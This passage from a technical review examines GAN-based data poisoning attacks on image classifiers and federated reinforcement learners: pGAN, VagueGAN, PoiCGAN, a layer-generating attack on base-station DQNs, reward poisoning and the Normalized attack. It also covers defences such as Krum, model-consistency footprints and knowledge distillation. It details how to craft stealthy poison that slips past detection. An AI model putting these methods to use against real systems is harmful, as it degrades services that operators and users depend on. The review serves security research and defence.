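In the brute-force version, the attacker gives an image a false label, trains the target network on it and measures the loss on a group of normal images. The attacker then changes one pixel value slightly and measures again, repeating this for every value to find which way to adjust the image. A handwritten digit from the MNIST data set has 784 values and a colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072, so adjusting an image once takes hundreds or thousands of trials.

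The generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It produces a poisoned image, and the target network trains on that image. The autoencoder is then trained using the target network's resulting loss and gradients on the normal images. Each round needs only one update of the target network, regardless of image size. This is not a GAN in the usual sense, because the target network, which Yang and colleagues call the discriminator, does not classify images as real or fake.

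The table gives the average time to produce one poisoned image on a single graphics card, and the lowest accuracy of the target network under each attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 96.82% on MNIST and 71.20% on CIFAR-10.

| Data set and size of normal group | Brute force | Generator | Speed-up | Accuracy (brute force / generator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 images | 4.18 s | 3.84 s | 1.09× | 9.67% / 16.41% |
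| MNIST, 1,000 images | 345.85 s | 3.88 s | 89× | 8.84% / 16.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 images | 259.60 s | 12.56 s | 21× | 20.81% / 23.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 3,447.8 s | 14.40 s | 239× | 20.51% / 20.74% |

The speed-up of 239 times quoted in the abstract is the largest in the results, and comes from the larger images and the largest group. For MNIST with a group of ten, the generator saves almost no time. The baseline is also a slow method that Yang and colleagues devised themselves, and they did not time the generator against back-gradient optimisation. However, the generator's running time hardly depended on the size of the group, which is useful because larger groups make the attack more stable.

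The accuracy figures overstate the danger. The attacker injects one poisoned image at a time into a small network, and Yang and colleagues concede that continuous retraining on a larger scale could weaken the effect. The poisoned images are also easy to detect. On MNIST, every poisoned image produced a clearly higher loss than any normal one, so a simple threshold separated the two groups.

### pGAN: damage and plausibility in one objective

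The GAN of Muñoz-González and colleagues, called pGAN, trains a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ together with a classifier $C$, which stands in for the victim. Their common objective is

$$\min_G \max_{D,C}\ \alpha V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\, W(C,G),$$

where

$$W(C,G) = -\big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[L_C(G(z|Y_p))] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x}[L_C(x)]\big).$$

$V$ is the conditional GAN objective of Mirza and Osindero, conditioned on $Y_p$, the label the attacker gives the poisoned images. In $W$, $L_C$ is the classifier's loss and $\lambda$ is the fraction of its training data that is poisoned. The bracket is therefore the classifier's normal training loss on a mixture of poisoned and genuine images. Because of the minus sign, the classifier raises $W$ by learning well, and the generator lowers $W$ by finding images on which the classifier does badly.

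The training algorithm updates the generator's weights using only the classifier's loss on the generated images. The second term of $W$ also depends on the generator, because poison changes the classifier's errors on genuine images, but the algorithm ignores this indirect effect. As a result, pGAN needs much less computation than solving the bi-level problem, but it no longer measures error on clean data, which is what the attacker wants to increase. It searches instead for images labelled 5 that the classifier does not recognise as 5s, and relies on the victim making more mistakes after learning to accept them.

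The weight $\alpha$ balances damage against plausibility. At $\alpha = 1$, only $V$ remains, and pGAN becomes an ordinary conditional GAN whose samples imitate the genuine class. At $\alpha = 0$, the discriminator has no influence, and only the generator's output range limits the poison.

Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated this with a linear classifier and two overlapping clouds of points. At $\alpha = 1$, the poisoned points covered the cloud whose label they carried. As $\alpha$ decreased, they moved towards the overlap with the other cloud, though at 0.2 most of them would still not have counted as outliers. At 0, they landed far from the overlap and severely distorted the classifier. When $\alpha$ was above 0, giving plausibility some weight, the damage in this simple example was very small.

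If $\lambda$ is small, the classifier trains on little poison during pGAN's training, so its signal to the generator is weak and the generator mostly learns to fool the discriminator. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore trained pGAN with a high share of poison even when they planned to inject much less.

In the main experiment, a network was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, with some of the genuine 5s in the training data replaced by pGAN images labelled 5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the error on clean test images rose from 2.5% to over 12% when 40% of the training set was poisoned. Because the two classes were the same size, this meant replacing 80% of the images labelled 5. Higher values of $\alpha$ did less damage. The attack also had less effect on pictures of sneakers and ankle boots from the Fashion-MNIST data set, where the error without an attack was 4.75%.

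A second experiment is more worrying because it needed far less poison. The victim learned all ten digits from 10,000 images, 4% of them poisoned. The share of 3s it misread as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while its overall error increased only slightly. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this. More training data made the victim more resistant to the general attack on 3s and 5s. With 20% of the data poisoned, the gap between poisoned and clean classifiers narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

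The defender in these experiments had 500 trusted images of each class. It measured how far each training image was from its five nearest neighbours among 20 randomly chosen trusted images, and discarded images beyond a threshold that keeps about 95% of genuine ones. For $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, this filter removed a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine data. The generator produces mostly typical images, while real handwriting includes unusual ones.

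However, the filter also removed little of the poison at $\alpha = 0$, where the discriminator plays no part. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that 3s and 5s are too similar for the filter to separate. If so, the experiment provides little evidence that the discriminator kept the poison hidden. A threshold on the loss, like the one Yang and colleagues used, would have been an interesting second test, because pGAN's generator is trained to produce images with a high loss.

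The attacker in these experiments knew the victim's training data and model, which Muñoz-González and colleagues admit is unrealistic in most cases. They found that pGAN did more damage than an attack that flips the labels of inconspicuous images. They did not compare it with bi-level attacks, which they considered to require too much computation for networks of this size, so it is unknown how much less damage pGAN does than these slower attacks.

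### Federated classifiers

A federated server receives only the models that participants (clients) upload, so an attacker can train on images that would look suspicious to a person, provided that the resulting model looks normal.

*A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack, VagueGAN, and a defence against it. Each malicious client trains a conditional GAN on its own images, stops training before the output becomes sharp, and replaces all its data with the resulting blurred and noisy images, which keep their correct labels. The damage comes from the poor quality of these images, and VagueGAN has no classifier to measure that damage.

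To control that quality, VagueGAN multiplies the discriminator's output by $1 + \kappa$ in both terms of the GAN objective, where the suppression factor $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Sun, Gao and colleagues derive from this that the generator's distribution settles at

$$p_g(x) = \frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}\, p_d(x),$$

where $p_d$ is the distribution of the real data. This can't be correct as it stands. At $\kappa = 0.2$, it makes every image two-thirds as likely as in the real data, but the probabilities in each distribution must add up to 1. A discriminator can also cancel the factor by scaling its output down by $1 + \kappa$, and the objective is then that of an ordinary GAN, whose best generator copies the real data exactly. In the experiments, a larger $\kappa$ did make the attack more damaging and easier to detect. The effect must therefore come from the way training proceeds in practice,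 and from stopping it early, and not from a different optimum.

The first tests used 60 clients, ten of which contributed in each of 200 rounds. The table shows the shared model's accuracy when 30% of the clients were malicious and all clients had similar data.

| Data set | No attack | Label flipping | Heavy random noise | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 97.46% |
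| Fashion-MNIST | 87.97% | 85.48% | 85.56% | 84.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.28% | 72.85% | 73.11% | 71.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.71% | 46.68% | 48.58% | 39.38% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.25% | 42.01% | 36.17% | 29.35% |

VagueGAN did the most damage on every data set, but the margin is small on the three easier ones. The comparison with label flipping is also uneven, because on those three data sets label flipping changed the labels of only one class, while VagueGAN replaced all the data of every malicious client. Heavy noise is a fairer comparison, and VagueGAN did clearly more damage than heavy noise only on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which have 100 classes each.

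The evidence for stealth is stronger. One common defence uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each uploaded model to two numbers, then looks for outliers. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with 20 clients, four of them malicious, this defence detected an average of 3.5 malicious clients when they flipped labels but only 0.6 when they used VagueGAN. A similar defence with a different compression method detected an average of 0.2 against VagueGAN.

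In the model-consistency defence, the server collects each client's uploads over 80 rounds and compresses each upload to two numbers. It then calculates the centre of these points and their average distance from it, which Sun, Gao and colleagues call the footprint. The server compares both measures with a baseline from at least one client that it trusts, and excludes clients that deviate too far. The centre exposes label flipping. Clients using VagueGAN have normal centres but very small footprints, which in one run were between 0.92 and 1.35, compared with between 3.29 and 8.33 for honest clients.

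Sun, Gao and colleagues attribute the small footprints to the similarity of the generated images. Repetition alone does not explain them, because honest clients also train on the same data in every round. The similarity fits the tendency of generators to produce only a few distinct outputs, which Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) call mode collapse in *Generative Models for Security*.

The defence found an average of 3.9 of the four VagueGAN clients and restored accuracy to 87.86%, almost the level without an attack. But the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence, which looks for a trait of this particular attack. They acknowledge that the defence assumes the attacker keeps using the same GAN. An attacker who varied the generator between rounds could enlarge the footprint, but the researchers did not test this.

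PoiCGAN, which Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, published in March 2026, aims at one specific error: the shared model should assign images of a source class to a target class. It needs no trigger in the image, unlike a backdoor. The discriminator learns from three kinds of pair:

- genuine source-class images with the target label, which it should accept as real
- genuine images of all other classes with their correct labels, which it should also accept
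- generated images with the target label, which it should reject

The generator receives random noise and the target label. To get past this discriminator, it can draw images that look like the source class, and these come out with the false label already attached. Genuine target-class images are also acceptable under that label, so the objective does not strictly force the generator to draw the source class, although the samples that Liu and colleagues show do move towards it. (Their printed formula for the generator's loss would train it to be caught, contrary to their description, and is probably a sign error.)

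As with VagueGAN, the result depends on how long the GAN is trained. Too few rounds produce images that lack the features of the source class, while too many turn the attack into plain label flipping, which conflicts more with the shared model's main task and succeeds less often. Liu and colleagues chose 200 rounds.

The experiments used photographs of power-line faults, steel defects and material textures, with 20 clients, 40% of them malicious. From round 50 on, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned data. On average, the shared model classified 83.97% of source-class images as the target class, between 15.57 and 30.8 percentage points more than under three earlier attacks. The abstract wrongly gives 83.97% as the margin over those attacks. Accuracy on the main task fell by almost nine points on average. The earlier attacks reduced it by 20 points or more, but a server that tracks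 accuracy could still detect the smaller drop.

PoiCGAN kept much of its effect against three defences. Under Krum, which keeps the updates closest to the majority, its success rate was 75% on textures. Under RLR, which adjusts the learning rate when clients' updates look anomalous, it was 70% on steel defects. Under FLAME, which combines clustering, pruning and added noise, it was 56.5% on power-line faults. The earlier attacks reached 8.7% to 55% under the same conditions. Since Liu and colleagues report each defence on only one data set, the figures don't show which defence is best. The power-line test set is also small, at 20 to 63 images per class. None of the three defences measures how consistent a client's models are over time, the property that exposed VagueGAN.

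### From a poisoned label to a poisoned transition

Much of pGAN's structure transfers to reinforcement learning. The condition can be a state and an action instead of a class label, and $\alpha$ can still balance plausibility against damage. GANs can also generate poisoned data other than images. Zhao and colleagues describe a GAN that creates false interaction records to manipulate the recommendation rankings of cloud services.

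Plausibility is a stricter requirement for transitions, though. Some handwritten digits are halfway between a 3 and a 5, and pGAN takes advantage of this, but a next state has to follow from the state and action before it. If a ball is at position 2 and moves one unit per step, its next position is 3. A generated transition that puts it at 3.4 contains only ordinary positions and speeds, but it breaks the rules of the environment. A defender who knows those rules, or has learned a good model of them, can calculate the error of 0.4.

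This gives the defender of a reinforcement learner a test that the defender of a classifier lacks. The test remains valid as the agent improves, because the ball moves the same way whatever policy the agent follows. However, a learned model may be inaccurate in states the agent has rarely visited, and in a highly random environment, 3.4 might be an unusual but genuine outcome. The defender would then need many transitions to see that such outcomes occur too often.

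A transition must also fit its neighbours. The next state in one record is the starting state of the following record, so a single invented transition breaks the sequence. To avoid this, the attacker has to invent a longer stretch that obeys the dynamics at every step and joins the real trajectory at both ends. pGAN's discriminator takes one image at a time and would not detect the break. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues assume that training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and Bauer and Bindschaedler describe the same assumption for generative models in general. This assumption does not hold for consecutive steps of a game. A DQN trains on shuffled transitions, so the break does not affect it and matters only if someone checks the buffer in order.

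pGAN's measure of damage is the hardest part to replace. The attacker could use the agent's training loss, the gap between its value estimate and the update target, where pGAN uses the classifier's loss. But a transition with a large gap may leave the ranking of the actions unchanged, or even improve it. A classifier's label also tells the network exactly what to output, while the target for a value estimate depends partly on the agent's own current estimates.

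An image of a 3 with the label 5 pushes a classifier toward the same wrong answer throughout training, but the effect of a poisoned transition can reverse as the agent's value estimates change. Suppose the reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the true next state has a value of 2, so the correct target is 1.8. If the attacker substitutes a next state that the agent currently values at 5, the target rises to 4.5. If the agent later learns that this state is worth only 1, the same record produces a target of 0.9 and pushes the estimate too low, without any further action by the attacker.

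Damage to an agent also takes longer to measure than damage to a classifier, which can be tested on a few hundred images as soon as training ends. The damage to an agent appears only when the changed policy plays further episodes, and the attacker usually lacks the equations for the environment needed to trace that damage back to the generator's weights. VA2C-P's score is closer to what a generator would need because it uses returns from real play, but it accounts for only the next update.

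In reinforcement learning, the direct counterpart of PoiCGAN would attach false rewards to believable states and actions. The attacks of Xu and colleagues already do this without a generator. VagueGAN's approach looks less promising because a blurred next state would usually fail a check against the environment's dynamics, although in a camera-based task it might be mistaken for a sensor fault.

The model-consistency defence might work better for federated reinforcement learning than for classifiers. Honest agents collect different data as their policies improve, so their models should vary more from round to round, while a generator trained once keeps producing the same kind of data. But Sun, Gao and colleagues tested the defence only on image classifiers, and it checks the uploaded models but not how they were produced. An attacker could therefore use the GAN to generate model parameters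 directly, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues do, without needing believable transitions.

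## A GAN attack on federated deep reinforcement learning

In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the GAN generates one layer of a neural network, which the server then averages into the shared model. This appears to be the only published attack that uses a GAN to poison a reinforcement learner, but there may be others because the relevant work is scattered across wireless networking, security and machine learning.

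### Base stations that learn when to sleep

The simulated mobile network has one large base station, which always stays on, and 20 small ones, which can sleep when traffic is light. Each small station runs a DQN that chooses between three modes. An active station uses full power. In sleep mode, the station shuts down its transmitter's front end and uses 50% of full power. Deep sleep reduces this to 15%, but the station takes longer to wake up.

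The state consists of the station's current mode and throughput, its own recent traffic load and that of the large station. The reward for station $n$ is

$$r_n = 0.25\,b_n - \epsilon_n - 0.05\,P_n,$$

where $b_n$ is the throughput (the data delivered per second), $\epsilon_n$ is the share of data packets lost and $P_n$ is the energy used. Sleeping through a quiet hour saves energy at little cost, while sleeping through a busy one sacrifices throughput.

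The large base station acts as the server. All the replay buffers are the same size, so every station has equal weight in the average:

$$\theta_G = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{n=1}^{20} \theta_n.$$

Each station then replaces its own parameters with $\theta_G$ and continues. The stations have between 3 and 11 users each and different traffic loads, so even honest models differ from one another. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the stations' models, three poisoned ones stood far apart from the rest if all stations had identical conditions, but were hard to pick out if conditions varied.

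The attacker controls the sleep software of a few small stations and can upload any parameters. For the GAN attack, it needs only the structure and parameters of the global model, which the server sends to every participant. It needs no traffic data, so it could register fake participants instead of taking over real stations.

### From past models to a false layer

A GAN needs many examples, but the server sends out only one global model per round. The DQN is small by modern standards. With 16 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and three outputs, it has 3,267 parameters, assuming the usual bias term for each neuron. Zhang and colleagues still considered this too many to learn from so few samples, so their generator produces only one layer. The attack has five steps:

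1. The malicious stations behave normally at first and save one layer of each global model they receive.
2. They train an autoencoder on the saved layers. Its second half, the decoder, learns to turn a short code into a full layer, and the attacker uses it as the starting point for the generator.
3. They train the generator against a discriminator, with the saved layers as the real examples.
4. They feed the generator random noise from a different distribution from the one used in training, which produces a false layer.
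5. They insert this layer into the latest global model, leave the other layers as they received them, and upload the result as their own work.

Zhang and colleagues don't make it entirely clear which layer they replace. They call it the bottom layer in the text, which usually means the one nearest the input, but they explicitly name the output layer in their algorithm. The first layer of this network has 1,088 parameters, and the output layer has 99. The output layer seems more likely, given the explicit mention. It would also be a sensible choice for an attacker, since it converts the network's internal features directly into the values of the three sleep modes.

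### Where the damage comes from

The GAN is not trained to cause damage, whereas pGAN includes a classifier for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues instead expect the harm to come from the change of noise in step 4, which they expect to give the false layer a similar distribution to the genuine ones but different information. They do not report the mean or variance of either noise distribution or measure how closely the false layers resemble genuine ones.

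If the new noise is similar to the training noise, the false layers should look genuine and do little harm. If it is very different, the generator produces outputs of a kind the discriminator never evaluated, so there is no particular reason to expect them to look genuine. Noise between these extremes might do some damage and still look somewhat genuine, but the attacker has no measure of damage to guide the choice.

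The attack could also do harm unrelated to the noise, because its examples go out of date. As the algorithm is written, the malicious stations stop saving layers once they have more than one batch, so the generator continues to imitate the global model from early in training. Each false layer then pulls the shared model back towards an earlier, less capable version. An old output layer may also fit badly with the newer layers beneath it.

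Second, the malicious stations stop contributing to training, because they upload the previous global parameters for the layers they leave alone. If 17 stations increase a weight by 0.1 and three leave it unchanged, the average rises by only 0.085. This slows learning by 15% but doesn't send it in the wrong direction.

An attacker could get both effects without a GAN by saving one old output layer and uploading it repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, or a layer of random weights with a realistic mean and spread, so their results show that the whole procedure is harmful, but not that the GAN causes the harm. Consistent with this doubt, they describe the generated parameters as a mere disturbance with no specific meaning. The GAN might still help by making the attack harder to detect, since a discriminator can learn how the weights in a genuine layer depend on one another, and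 independently drawn random weights would not reproduce those dependencies.

### How far one participant can move an average

Suppose five participants each upload a single parameter. Four send 1.0 and the malicious fifth sends −1.0, so the average is 0.6. A server can easily spot the odd value. If the malicious participant sends a more plausible 0.8, the average is 0.96, so the attack shifts the average only a tenth as far in that round.

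Small shifts can add up over many rounds if the honest participants repair them slowly. In an example where the best value is 1.0, the attacker always uploads a value 0.2 below that of the honest participants, which lowers the average by 0.04 per round. If the honest participants close half the gap to 1.0 each time they train, the average settles at 0.92. If they close only a tenth of it, the average settles at 0.6, the same level the crude attack reached in one round.

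This only works if the false values always err in the same direction, because shifts in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The GAN attack uses fresh noise for each upload, so its false layers need some consistent error to cause lasting damage. Imitating an early version of the model would provide one.

### Results, and two attacks without a GAN

Zhang and colleagues compared the GAN with two simpler attacks. In the reward-flipping attack, the compromised stations find transitions with high rewards in their own replay buffers and turn these rewards negative. This changes about 5% of their data, and they then train as usual.

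The other attack, which they call regularisation-based, changes the malicious stations' loss function. A DQN normally minimises the squared difference between the update target and its own estimate. The attack adds the two instead, and includes a penalty for moving away from the global model:

$$L = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + Q(s,a)\right)^2 + \omega\,\lVert\theta_{\text{local}} - \theta_{\text{global}}\rVert^2.$$

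The first term makes the attack harmful, the second keeps the parameters inconspicuous, and $\omega$ sets the balance between them. pGAN involves the same trade-off but uses a discriminator instead of a simple distance.

Zhang and colleagues intend the first term to make each estimate the negative of the true return, so that the worst action gets the highest value. The formula doesn't quite do this, because the sign flips again at every later step. For example, if a station receives a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.8, as in the simulations, the true return is 5, but the loss is lowest at an estimate of about −0.56 instead of −5. The formula does reverse the preference for immediate rewards, which was evidently enough to do serious damage.

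The table shows how much each attack reduced performance when three of the 20 stations were compromised. Energy efficiency is the total data delivered divided by the total energy used.

| Attack | Loss of throughput | Loss of energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flipping | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| GAN | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| Regularisation-based | 69.3% | 79.5% |

The abstract gives losses of 34% and 77% but doesn't specify the attack or measure for either. Judging by their size, 34% belongs to the GAN attack and 77% to the regularisation-based attack. But neither number appears in the results or matches the loss of throughput or energy efficiency, so the figures in the table are safer to quote.

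Three stations with average traffic carry 15% of the small stations' load. Even a complete shutdown of all three would not explain a 36.5% loss of throughput, so the GAN attack must have damaged the decisions of honest stations as well. The loss from reward flipping is small enough to have come mainly from the compromised stations.

The GAN attack outperformed reward flipping, but that was a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues had already found that flipping a small share of rewards is a weak attack, and here the compromised stations still trained on 95% genuine data. The regularisation-based attack caused about two to three times as much loss as the GAN, with almost no extra computation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its more aggressive objective, which is designed to drive the model towards bad decisions. But it needs the malicious stations' local training data, which the GAN attack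 does not.

### Three defences

The first defence is Krum, which Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline. In their version, the server calculates each uploaded model's average distance from the others and makes the model with the smallest average distance the new global model. The server discards the other 19, so an extreme upload can't distort the result. But if the server chooses a malicious model, every station receives it.

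The server compares models using an unusual distance, the difference between how far each has moved from the previous global model. If one station raises a parameter from 1.0 to 1.2 and another lowers it from 1.0 to 0.8, both have moved by 0.2, so the distance between their models is zero. If the simulations followed this formula, Krum did not account for the direction of the updates and was a weak test of stealth.

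A server that compared the parameters themselves might still accept a malicious model. All honest stations start from the previous global model, and training on different traffic tends to move their parameters in different directions. If four stations' models each move one unit in perpendicular directions, they end up 1.41 units from each other but only one unit from the starting point. A malicious model that copies most of the previous global model stays near that point, so it can look more typical than the honest ones. This advantage would come from copying the other layers, which doesn't require a GAN.

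The second defence also runs on the server. It uses the same distance to select a small set of models that look reliable, trains an autoencoder on their parameters, and reconstructs every uploaded model. The server excludes any model whose reconstruction error is above the average. An honest station with unusual traffic may pass, because the autoencoder checks for a familiar pattern of parameters and not only for closeness to the other models. However, unless all the errors are identical, some are above the average, so this rule excludes honest stations even when there is no attack.

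The third defence, knowledge distillation, runs on the stations and trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Each station keeps a local model, which chooses its actions, and a separate copy of the global model. Only the copy goes back to the server. The station feeds its own data to both networks, converts their action values into probabilities, and measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. For example, action values of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the local model outputs those values and the global copy outputs 1, 2 and 0, the divergence is 0.42.

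If the divergence exceeds a threshold $\Theta$, the station treats the global model as possibly poisoned. The local model then trains only on the station's own data, and the copy learns from the local model before being uploaded. Below the threshold, the local model learns from both the station's data and the copy, and the station returns the copy unchanged. Malicious stations can therefore shift the global model unopposed until the divergence at some honest station exceeds $\Theta$, but honest stations never act on the global model directly.

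All three defences worked against reward flipping, even with five compromised stations, restoring throughput and energy efficiency to at least 95% of their normal levels. The autoencoder did best. The next table shows the results for the other two attacks as percentages of performance without an attack. In each cell, throughput comes first and energy efficiency second.

| Attack | No defence | Krum | Autoencoder | Knowledge distillation |
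|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 63.5% / 71.3% | Little better than no defence | About 82% / 78% | 95.3% / 95.7% |
| Regularisation-based | 30.7% / 20.5% | At best 74.6% / 72.3% | Up to 81.2% / 82.3% | Almost 100% / at least 94.2% |

The autoencoder figures for the GAN attack are based on the assumption that the reported improvements of 29.9% and 9.4% are relative to performance under attack. The GAN runs had three compromised stations, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how many were compromised in the runs that tested the regularisation-based attack with defences.

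These results are the best argument for the GAN attack. Krum undid much of the damage from the regularisation-based attack but almost none of the damage from the GAN attack. With either of the server's defences in place, the two attacks did similar damage to the network, although the regularisation-based attack did far more when there was no defence. The GAN attack is therefore harder to filter out, but it is still uncertain whether this is due to the generated layer or the copied ones.

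Knowledge distillation was clearly the best defence against both attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tested starting the regularisation-based attack about 50 episodes into training and switching on the defence at about episode 125. Energy efficiency then recovered, so the damage was reversible as long as the stations kept learning. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well the stations perform without federated learning. A station that trains alone is also immune to poisoned uploads, so it is hard to tell how much of the 95% depends on cooperation.

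### The claimed limit on damage

Zhang and colleagues also argue that knowledge distillation can withstand any type of poisoning attack, because the probability that an honest station chooses the wrong action can't exceed

$$P_{NO} = \frac{\Theta}{\overline{E_0}}.$$

$E_0$ is the smallest divergence that makes the second-best action tie with the best one in a particular state, and $\overline{E_0}$ is its average over the training data. Changing a decision requires a divergence of at least $E_0$ in that state, and the threshold $\Theta$ limits the average divergence, so the attacker can change only a limited number of decisions.

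The argument assumes that each station's own data are always enough for it to learn the best action. If that were true, the stations would have little reason to train together. The proof also bounds the divergence of the global copy from the local model, while the algorithm tests the divergence of the local model from the global copy, and the two generally differ.

The formula for $E_0$ also contains an error. It uses the exponentials of the action values without dividing them by their sum to make them probabilities. For values of 2, 1 and 0, the sum is about 11.1, so the formula gives 1.12 instead of 0.10. If every state had these values and the threshold were 0.05, the formula would limit wrong actions to about 4.5%, but the corrected limit would be about 50%.

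Even the corrected formula doesn't give an upper limit, because the attacker can target the states where the smallest change is enough to alter the decision. Suppose that altering the decision takes a change of 0.01 in half the states and 0.19 in the other half. The average is 0.10, so with a threshold of 0.005 the formula gives a limit of 5% of decisions, but an attacker who targeted only the first half could alter 50%. The decisions that take the least change to alter are those where the two best actions have almost the same value, so many of these alterations would do little harm. The simulations are good evidence that the defence works against the attacks Zhang and colleagues tried, but the proof doesn't show that it works against every attack.

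### Rewards with a direction

A federated attack can include an explicit measure of damage without using a generator. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker that changes only the rewards of the agents it controls. At each local training step, it moves them in the direction that lowers the agent's objective $J$ the fastest:

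$$\hat{r} = r - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_r J}{\lVert\nabla_r J\rVert}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_r J$ measures how the objective changes with a small change in each reward, and $\epsilon$ sets the total size of the change to the rewards. The malicious agent then trains on the false rewards $\hat{r}$ and uploads the result.

With PPO, the agents also share a critic, and an attacker that poisons this critic can no longer rely on it to choose the best corruption. Ma and colleagues therefore give the malicious agent two critics. It trains the public one on false rewards and uploads it, and trains the private one on true rewards and keeps it across rounds. This was more effective than using a single critic. VA2C-P also relies on a critic of its own, but Ma, Etesami and Rathi explain in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* that it becomes weaker in federated training because the frequent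 exchange of models keeps resetting the attacker's critic before it has learned enough.

In the 2023 experiments, the agents trained for 50 local steps in each of 200 rounds, and the server took a plain average. With $\epsilon$ at 1, one malicious agent could damage a system of three or four agents, and the damage was greater with PPO than with a basic policy-gradient method. With $\epsilon$ at 100, one malicious agent could poison a system of 100. When Ma and colleagues kept $\epsilon$ at 1 and enlarged the CartPole system from four agents to 100, the attack still worked as long as the share of malicious agents stayed the same. This is expected with averaging, because each agent's influence is inversely proportional to the number of agents.

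Ma and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server runs each uploaded policy for ten episodes and weights it by its average reward. This helped in a system of two agents but did not restore normal performance, and it left the more complex HalfCheetah robot vulnerable. The weighting is also unsafe when rewards can be negative, because the server divides each average reward by the sum of all of them. Average rewards of 100 and −150, for example, give the better policy a weight of −2 and the worse one a weight of 3.

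### Robust averages and how to beat them

Servers can also replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle value of each parameter. With the trimmed mean, it discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Suppose four honest participants send 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, which have a median of 1.0. If an attacker sends −1.0 as a fifth value, the median drops to 0.9. Sending 0.5 would have the same effect, so the attacker gains nothing from the more extreme value. If all four honest participants had sent 1.0, neither value would have moved the median. The attacker can therefore move the median because honest participants send different values, and the base stations' values differ widely because they handle different traffic.

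Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack against such rules. Earlier attacks tried to move the combined update as far as possible, but a large change in length need not change its direction. Their Normalized attack maximises the change in direction instead:

$$\max \left\lVert \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} - \frac{\hat{g}}{\lVert\hat{g}\rVert} \right\rVert,$$

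where $g$ is the combined update without the attack and $\hat{g}$ is the combined update with it. The attacker searches first for the best direction for the malicious uploads and then for the best length, trying each candidate on the server's rule. It therefore has to know that rule. In the main experiments, it could also see every honest agent's update.

With nine malicious agents out of 30, the attack reduced the reward on LunarLander from 219.3 to −33.3 when the server used the median. On CartPole, it reduced the reward from 500 to 101.4 under FedPG-BR, a rule made for reinforcement learning in which the server also collects some experience itself. An attacker who saw only the malicious agents' updates still reduced the reward to 242.6. None of the earlier attacks that Fang and colleagues tried substantially damaged FedPG-BR. One of them uploads random noise, which resembles the comparison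 missing from the GAN study, except that the noise isn't designed to look plausible.

Their defence divides the agents into five groups, each of which trains its own policy, and the five policies vote on each action. This restored the CartPole reward to 500. Fang and colleagues also prove that the chosen action won't change if the number of malicious agents is no more than about half the difference in votes between the two leading actions. With five groups, this guarantee covers at most two malicious agents, but the experiments had nine. On average, the groups also had the same share of malicious agents as the whole system. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the defence worked so well.

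The Normalized attack would be a harder baseline for the GAN attack to beat than reward flipping. The GAN attack has also not been tested against the median, the trimmed mean or FedPG-BR, so its success against one version of Krum is little evidence of how well it would work against robust averaging in general.

### Why nobody seems to have generated the experience

A malicious participant in federated learning controls its own replay buffer, so it could fill the buffer with GAN-generated transitions and train on them. This would usually be unnecessary, since the participant can also upload false parameters directly.

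This indirect approach could make sense for an attacker who can't change the participant's software. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who buys a device in a federated system and feeds false signals to its sensors. The device then follows the normal training procedure on false data, and a generator could help keep those signals consistent over time. No published attack appears to use a generator this way. Ma and colleagues call the poisoning of federated reinforcement learning almost unexplored, and they mention no GAN in their review of earlier work.

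## Generators that attack trained agents

The generators in this section falsify the observations of agents that have finished training, so they are test-time attacks rather than poisoning. Studies of them are still relevant to poisoning because they show how much a generator can learn about a victim that makes decisions in sequence, where its actions affect what it sees next.

### Giving the victim a new goal

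Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, made DQN agents that had mastered Pong pursue a different goal. The normal game gives +1 when the ball gets past the opponent and −1 when it gets past the agent. The attacker's reward is +1 whenever the ball hits the middle fifth of the opponent's side, wherever the opponent is.

The attacker places an adversarial transformer network (ATN) in front of the victim. Despite its name, this is an ordinary image-processing network, unrelated to the transformers used in language models. It takes the screen $x$ and produces a small disturbance $g_\theta(x)$, so that the victim sees $x + g_\theta(x)$. Tretschk and colleagues treat the two networks as a single DQN:

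$$Q_{\text{joint}}(x,a) = Q_\phi(x + g_\theta(x),\, a),$$

where $\phi$ are the victim's parameters and $\theta$ those of the ATN. The joint network plays Pong, stores its transitions with the attacker's reward in place of the game score, and trains on them like any other DQN. The gradient passes back through the victim without changing it and adjusts only $\theta$. Because the update target includes the value of the next state, the ATN can learn disturbances that pay off many steps later, such as moving the paddle into position long before the ball arrives.

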